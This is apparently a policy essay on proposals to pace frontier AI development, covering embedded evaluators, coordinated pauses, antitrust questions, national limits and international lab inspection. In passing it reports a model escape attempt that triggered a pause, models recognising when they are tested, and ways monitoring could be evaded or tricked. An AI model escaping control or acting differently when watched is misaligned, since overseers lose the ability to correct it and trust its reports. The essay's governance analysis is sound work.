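A company that fears losing its place has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to bring this about in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, which he compared to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it.

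His first step is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company was keeping its promises during training as well as before release. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination might be illegal. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

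Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said the steps need not happen in strict order. He also wanted companies to start setting standards together rather than wait for legislation, which he feared would be too slow, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, supported the call for stronger safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

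Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders but do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun work with embedded evaluators. The company has also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, except in safety work. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement directly, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

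In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies have kept only part of their promise to give evaluators access. They have let evaluators in but haven't given them full access, because it is expensive and annoying and the companies have intellectual property to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions whether evaluators with financial or personal ties to Anthropic can be independent.

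On the second step, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September and were reportedly planning an industry standards body. An older body, the Frontier Model Forum, already helps its members share information. Just Security notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to it, but Musk's company and all the smaller developers do not. The three companies' talks had produced no agreed limit on the speed of development when Amodei published his second essay, in which he turned to legislation. On the third step, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

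### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement.

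The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Some signatories had made no promise like Anthropic's, so the accord extends outside scrutiny to more companies than Amodei's essay did. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Still, controls, auditors and committees don't limit how fast a company develops AI, so a company could pass an audit of all its commitments while training its next model at full speed.

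### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Researchers had worked out a more demanding form of company cooperation three years earlier. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous discovery at one company should trigger a pause at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
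2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer secures the dangerous model against escape and theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
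5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause Alaga and Schuett described would begin only after a specific finding and last as long as the problem did, unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter. They described four versions. In the first, developers would pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they would agree in advance to pause together. In the third, a single auditor would test every participant's models and alert the other participants when a model failed. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

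Some of the hardest decisions remain open. Somebody would have to define failure strictly enough to catch dangerous models, but not so strictly that companies were always pausing. They would also have to decide which models were similar enough to a failed one to be stopped too. Without a law or a contract, the scheme would depend on goodwill, perhaps with whistleblowers or an auditor to expose cheating.

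OpenAI's September pause resembled the second and fourth steps, although an escape attempt triggered it rather than a failed test. It lacked the third step. OpenAI did not report the pause until about 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A shared auditor could have told Anthropic sooner, but Anthropic would have had no obligation to stop.

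### Whether companies may agree to slow down

The biggest legal obstacle that Alaga and Schuett identified was antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that harm competition. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some such agreements, including price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, according to Lawfare.

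Section 1 does not prohibit a company from pausing alone, because that involves no agreement. A joint pause is legally riskier because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law partly protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight don't think it removes the risk. Felstead (2026) likewise warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested that summer.

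Companies have had less government guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, asked for views on new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they had issued no replacement by July.

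Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could have certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to discuss safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect established firms from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Some members of Congress shared these doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

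The suspicion that such agreements would harm competition has some basis. The companies setting a safety threshold would also be competitors, and a threshold that keeps out dangerous models could also keep out a rival's safe ones. But a slowdown among the leading companies might help smaller developers catch up, so the effect on competition depends on the terms of the agreement.

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety is different from agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about dangerous AI behaviour, but says it may not cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. As of October 2026, companies could compare safety findings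 with some confidence that this was legal, but it was unsettled whether a joint pause would be.

AI companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. These reviews often take months, according to Just Security, and no training pause of 2026 lasted that long. ProMarket counters that the department worked much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A favourable letter makes a lawsuit less likely but does not rule one out.

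A shared auditor might avoid some of the legal problems, since companies would not have to exchange sensitive information directly. The fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids more of them, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

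## National limits on the pace of development

A government can order every developer in its territory to slow down. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published ideas for such limits. Amodei addressed the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* to legislators. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for companies, which a government could also write into law.

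### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe five rules:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
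2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators, under a system modelled on bank supervision.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
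5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

In June Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and suggested that stricter rules might become necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The waiting period and the thresholds are stricter rules of that kind, and they also apply to what a company does internally. The Observer column *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends treating AI like medicines, with research at full speed and checks before public release. Under that arrangement, a company could keep an untested model in-house and use it to develop its successor.

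The waiting period would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means an AI system designing and building its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company had not reached that point. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep self-improvement from running out of control and give people time to study each new model.

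An example with invented numbers shows when the rule would matter. Suppose the next model needs six months of work at the pace researchers manage with their current AI. If a new model doubles that pace, they finish in three months. If they must wait 90 days before using it, they do half the work at the old pace and the rest in six weeks, for a total of four and a half months. If the new model makes research ten times faster, they finish in 18 days without the wait and in about 100 days with it. The rule slows research little while AI is a modest help, and a great deal once AI does nearly all the work. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, the work in the tenfold case would take about a month instead of 18 days.

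A company could try to evade the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count, or by labelling capability research as safety work. thezvi has a similar worry about the risk assessments, which he thinks any company could game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one of its own.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

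Like Pachocki, they would base the thresholds on perplexity together with other evaluations. The formula for perplexity is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Developers track perplexity throughout pre-training, so a limit on it could take effect before a model was finished.

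Perplexity is a poor measure of what Altman and Brockman most want to limit, because it doesn't show how clever a model is compared with a person. Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same text and correct for how each model divides it up. Post-training, which accounts for a growing share of progress, can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. The "other evaluations" would have to fill these gaps, but OpenAI has not said which ones it would use.

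At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The company has begun publishing its own perplexity figures to encourage a common measure. OpenAI does not say who would judge whether a developer had met the standard. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and he left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

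### Who would measure, and what would happen at the limit

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, but he doesn't say where the thresholds should be set. He would leave that to a qualified agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a milder response when a company crosses a threshold. They would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies that pass it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing development would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible unless the government prepares now.

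| Proposal | What the limit depends on | Who would judge | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's waiting period** | Whether a new model is much more capable | A qualified agency could extend the wait | No work on future models for 60 to 90 days, except safety work |
| **Amodei's thresholds** | Capability compared with safeguards | An agency such as CAISI | Regulators can block training or deployment |
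| **OpenAI's evolving limit** | Perplexity, other evaluations and monitorability | Nobody named | The developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient |
| **Fist and colleagues** | How dangerous automated AI research has become | The government, with better information from companies | Incentives to shift to safer work |

Measurement is the least developed part of all these proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made the same criticism of an earlier OpenAI framework, which covered overriding state law in detail but covered measurement methods, thresholds and assessors in much less detail. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

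*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The difficulty of detecting violations from outside is serious for a treaty but less so for a national law, because a government can demand a company's records, question its staff and put evaluators in the building.

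Whoever does the measuring would have great power over the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. Amodei's exemption for smaller developers weakens that complaint, since the rules would burden his own company and not start-ups, but the exemption doesn't prevent the regulator from becoming too close to the companies it regulates.

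Existing laws do not set a limit on how fast companies can develop frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote in June that the laws passed so far were not enough, though they had felt like all that was possible. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP determines which developers have these duties, but it does not cap the size of a training run. None of the three laws requires a company to wait before using a model to build the next one.

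Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations. thezvi agrees on both points.

### Regulating at home first

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) outlines a domestic-first plan, in which a government would start by regulating its own developers strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level. Other countries might then regulate their developers too, which would make a treaty unnecessary. If they did not, the government would seek an international agreement later. Richard Ngo suggests something similar in his critique of AI 2040. Larsen's title refers to the AI 2040 plan for a US–China agreement, not to Greenblatt's Plan A.

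The plan is attractive because a country can start it without other countries' agreement, and would already have working tests and inspectors by the time it opened negotiations. Its weakness is the long slowdown that Larsen thinks would be needed to bring risk to an acceptable level.

Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow a period of AI-driven acceleration about sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a government would have to take away roughly 60 per cent of developers' research compute to halve the pace (54 to 72 per cent across that interval). A waiting period alone might not halve the pace until AI is doing most of the research.

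### The cost in lead

How long a country can slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate by Emberson (2026) that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei says a lead rarely exceeds six to 12 months, but this is an insider's judgement, not a measurement.

The size of the American lead also depends on what one measures. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward rather than catch up with it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for pacing to endanger the West's position, and cites revenue and benchmark scores as evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Comparisons of released models can miss stronger models that companies haven't released.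 If Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, as Amodei claims, its public models understated its lead by up to four months.

The cost of slowing down is simple to calculate if the rival carries on as before:

remaining lead = *L* − *T* × (*r* − *s*)

The lead that remains after a slowdown is *L* − *T* × (*r* − *s*), where *L* is the starting lead in months, *T* is the length of the slowdown in months, and *r* and *s* are the speeds of the rival and the leader as shares of the normal pace. A country that is seven months ahead and develops at half speed for a year makes six months of normal progress while its rival makes 12. Its lead shrinks to 7 − 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 month.

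| Starting lead | Lead left after a year at half speed | Rival draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | None | 12 months |
| **7 months** | 1 month | 14 months |
| **12 months** | 6 months | 24 months |

A milder slowdown can last longer, but the total delay is the same. At three-quarters of the normal pace, a seven-month lead lasts 28 months, and development ends up seven months behind where it would have been. Greenblatt's Plan B assumes a lead of one to three years, so on Finke's figure the United States doesn't yet have a large enough lead for it. A fixed ceiling uses up the lead faster. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If American developers stopped at that ceiling, a rival seven months behind would reach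 it seven months later and could then go past it.

The rival's speed may change too. Chinese developers that distil American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. If that reduced their pace to three-quarters of normal, a year of American development at half speed would shorten the US lead by three months instead of six. But if the rival automated its research during that year and doubled its pace, the United States would lose 18 months and end up 11 months behind.

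### The objection about China

The strongest reason not to slow down alone is that a rival may win, and Amodei takes it seriously. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants to slow China as well. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and wants limits on China's remote use of data centres. The Indian Express reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Fist and colleagues likewise want to extend the American lead, to allow more time for managing risks.

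Such measures could offset part of the lead lost to a slowdown. In the calculation above, each extra month of lead allows two more months at half speed. But the measures would have to work quickly, because a year at half speed uses up most of a seven-month lead.

The New Indian Express column objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It draws on the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The column interprets the model as showing that greater fear of catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, ends the sprint. That is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, as Amodei proposes to do with incident data. It is less conclusive against chip controls, because the capability gap is also one of the model's four parameters, and a country further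 behind is less likely to overtake the leader.

Chip controls may also hinder the second half of the domestic-first plan. According to Observer, China has voiced concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Fist and colleagues expect chip controls to have the opposite effect, since a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are possible, because a country that is further behind has more to gain from a mutual slowdown but also more reason to suspect that the agreement would keep it behind.

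## Inspectors inside the laboratories

A government can send evaluators into its own country's AI companies, but it has no right to enter a rival country's. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development across borders. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures.

### What the employees asked for

The signatories want Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet or commit their companies to using that option.

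Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed *Pacing the Frontier*. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the letter that day, counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, cites a rough estimate that almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

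OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said frontier development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but did not say how fast would be too fast. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

The request was modest enough that some doubters signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take.

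Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt AI development, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. The AI Daily Brief lists another complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop on their own. Both complaints point to a real gap, because a company can spend years supporting the development of ways to slow or stop AI without agreeing when to use them.

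Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He also expects the tools to take so long to build that work must begin before people agree whether to use them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also favors preparing, because nobody has defined what pacing would involve and politicians who suddenly become frightened may do something crude, such as closing a laboratory or two. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) want the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

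### Whole-Lab Inspection

Eight days after the statement, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, replied that governments already had the tools they needed. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. It would work roughly as follows:

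1. Each country opens its frontier companies and their data centres to the other's inspectors. Choussat and Khoja don't name the companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would be obvious candidates.
2. The companies give inspectors read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and records of how they use their chips.
3. AI agents search this material for possible violations, and the inspectors investigate whatever the agents flag.
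4. Inspectors also work alongside the staff, question them about their projects and examine the hardware.
5. The main chip suppliers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors compare the total with the compute that companies have declared, in case some chips are missing.

Inspectors would see about as much as a company's head of information security but would have no power to operate its systems. Choussat and Khoja say companies already collect much of this material, because most record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments.

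Inspections could slow AI development only if the two governments first agreed on a rule, which would determine what the inspectors looked for.

| Rule | What inspectors would examine | Breach they could detect |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI research by AI systems working alone** | The jobs that use most compute, and how long AI agents work without supervision | An AI system running its own capability experiments or starting a training run |
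| **Limits on post-training** | The training data, and the model's abilities before and after | Training in a forbidden subject, or a bigger improvement than the rule allows |
| **Some data centres for inference only** | The hardware and the job logs | A pre-training run at one of those sites |

Choussat and Khoja believe that inspection alone could support many years of delay, long enough to develop better ways of checking. They offer no calculation, and the length of the delay would also depend on whether either side could hide a project. They suggest that the United States could slow its own companies first and then offer China a reciprocal audit, which would fit Larsen's domestic-first plan.

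### Trade and military secrets

Choussat and Khoja would do little to keep trade secrets from the other country's inspectors. They argue that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state can also recruit insiders or break into a company's network. A country that refused inspection in order to race ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets too.

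But a spy usually learns less than an inspector would, since a spy might obtain part of a training method months late, while an inspector could read all the code on the day it changed. If American models are about seven months ahead, as Finke's figure suggests, the United States would have more to lose from inspections than China. It might still accept them, because a lead matters less while both countries are holding back. If the agreement collapsed, however, China would keep everything its inspectors had learned.

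Military secrets are a harder problem, and Choussat and Khoja set out no safeguard for them. If a company also works for its country's armed forces, its messages and code could reveal military plans to a rival. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Whole-Lab Inspection would also be unusually intrusive. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, inspectors from rival states have mostly examined particular items, while those from international institutions had broader access.

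Automated inspection might reduce the exposure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors rarely saw the rest. An official from a researcher's own country could also sit in on interviews. Inspectors relying on the AI system would have to trust that it had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it into missing a violation. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use a company's own AI agents for this, but agents supplied by the company under inspection are an obvious weak point.

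Some Chinese experts also want inspection to reveal less. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours independent checks that don't expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Such checks would allow far less access than letting American inspectors move freely through a Chinese laboratory.

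### Why research is harder to monitor than training

Aaron Scher of MIRI assumes a treaty that halts the development of superintelligence and asks how governments could verify a ban on research that advances frontier AI. He leaves open exactly which research they would ban. Such a ban would matter because better algorithms would gradually undo a treaty that limited only chips.

A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips, but a researcher can test a new idea on very few. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, or with about 10^21 FLOP in total. The largest training runs use more than 100,000 times that many FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s.

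Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run at a known data centre and look for relevant methods that were not known before the ban. A secret group might still invent something on a few hidden chips, but it would struggle to use it at the sites with the most compute.

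The shortage of experts also helps inspectors. Scher estimates the number of relevant people at anywhere from a few thousand, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Authorities could interview these people and reward those who report violations. He cites as a precedent the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

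Criminal penalties would discourage most researchers and investors from taking part in frontier research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. The guess depends on people doing the research, because the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system.

Automation could also help a covert project by replacing scarce experts with copies of a model, which are much harder to find than people. The project would then need only compute. At known companies, automation may make inspection easier in one respect, because constantly monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring employees. But Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their successors, even evaluators inside the company may not know whether the work is proceeding safely.

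A research ban is therefore easier to verify if it begins before AI can do most of the research. Scher suggests, among other measures, preventing companies from building such AI. A treaty might, for example, limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits would also make models worse at programming, which many customers pay for. Testers also cannot yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was harmless.

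Scher lists 28 measures in all. Some of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, make violations less likely without detecting any.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert projects** | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Several are well established |
| **Known developers** | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, advance registration of research plans | Signed declarations by staff are easy to introduce; automated code review still has to be made trustworthy |
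| **Known chips** | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI systems are working on | Most need substantial research |
| **Spread of dangerous AI** | 3 | Stronger security for models, algorithms and data | Companies can start now, but well-resourced states may defeat their security |

Governments could misuse many of these powers. Software that monitors researchers' devices could help a repressive government find dissidents, and a vague ban could stop harmless research. Scher acknowledges both dangers and considers whistleblowing one of the safer measures because it is minimally invasive.

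### Whether anyone can verify software

Some opponents think no inspector could verify a limit on software. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature". It argues that satellites can't observe AI progress as they can some kinds of pollution, and that inspectors couldn't check companies in such a large authoritarian country. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues more carefully that when cheating is hard to see, a formal agreement can restrain the honest party while the other carries on. R Street therefore recommends talking to China without signing anything.

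The sceptics are right that a finished model reveals little about how its developer made it. Scher would test models for unexplained improvements, but he treats the results only as a reason to investigate further. Researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be after a given training run, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Inspectors inside a company would have much more evidence, because they could watch its staff make the model. A large training run leaves traces in the code, the job logs, the electricity use and the conversations of the people running it. To hide one, a company would have to keep all these records consistent with each other and with the products it released. The Dossier is right that this depends on China letting inspectors in, but that is a political obstacle, and the United States would have to overcome a similar one at home.

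Spot checks may also become possible. Mowshowitz points to MIRI research showing that an inspector can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough information. In principle, inspectors could rerun a random sample of a company's declared work on a computer they trusted and compare the results. If a share *f* of the declared jobs is false and inspectors rerun *n* of them, their chance of catching at least one is:

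chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If inspectors rerun 300 jobs chosen at random and one job in 100 is false, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only one job in 100,000 is false, the chance is 0.3 per cent. Random checks could therefore expose widespread cheating but would usually miss a single small experiment. Inspectors could improve their odds by checking the largest jobs first, but would need whistleblowers and code review to find the small ones.

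No check at a known site can show that a country has no secret ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, explains that one forbidden training run proves a breach, but no number of clean inspections rules out a breach elsewhere. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. The claim that software can't be verified is therefore too strong for large training runs at known companies, if inspectors have full access, but it is much more persuasive for small experiments and for sites that inspectors don't know about.

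### The first resident evaluators

The closest thing to Whole-Lab Inspection today is at Anthropic. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October it gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team's six researchers have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

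Such access should reveal problems that tests of finished models miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal Science, notes that outsiders could not have discovered or verified the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026.

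Six people can see only a small part of a company's work. Going by the staff numbers in Mowshowitz's post, Anthropic has one METR researcher for about every 930 employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A treaty would need far more inspectors or reliable automated review.

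Inspection would also need penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because bank inspectors are effective only if the government can punish the violations they find. METR can publish its findings, but it can't order Anthropic to stop a training run.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One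 of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Inspectors who rely on interviews would face the same reluctance unless the law protected the people they questioned.

### What still needs new technology

Governments could introduce resident inspectors, interviews, record checks and whistleblower rewards with existing technology. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. For AI, governments mainly lack trained inspectors and legal authority.

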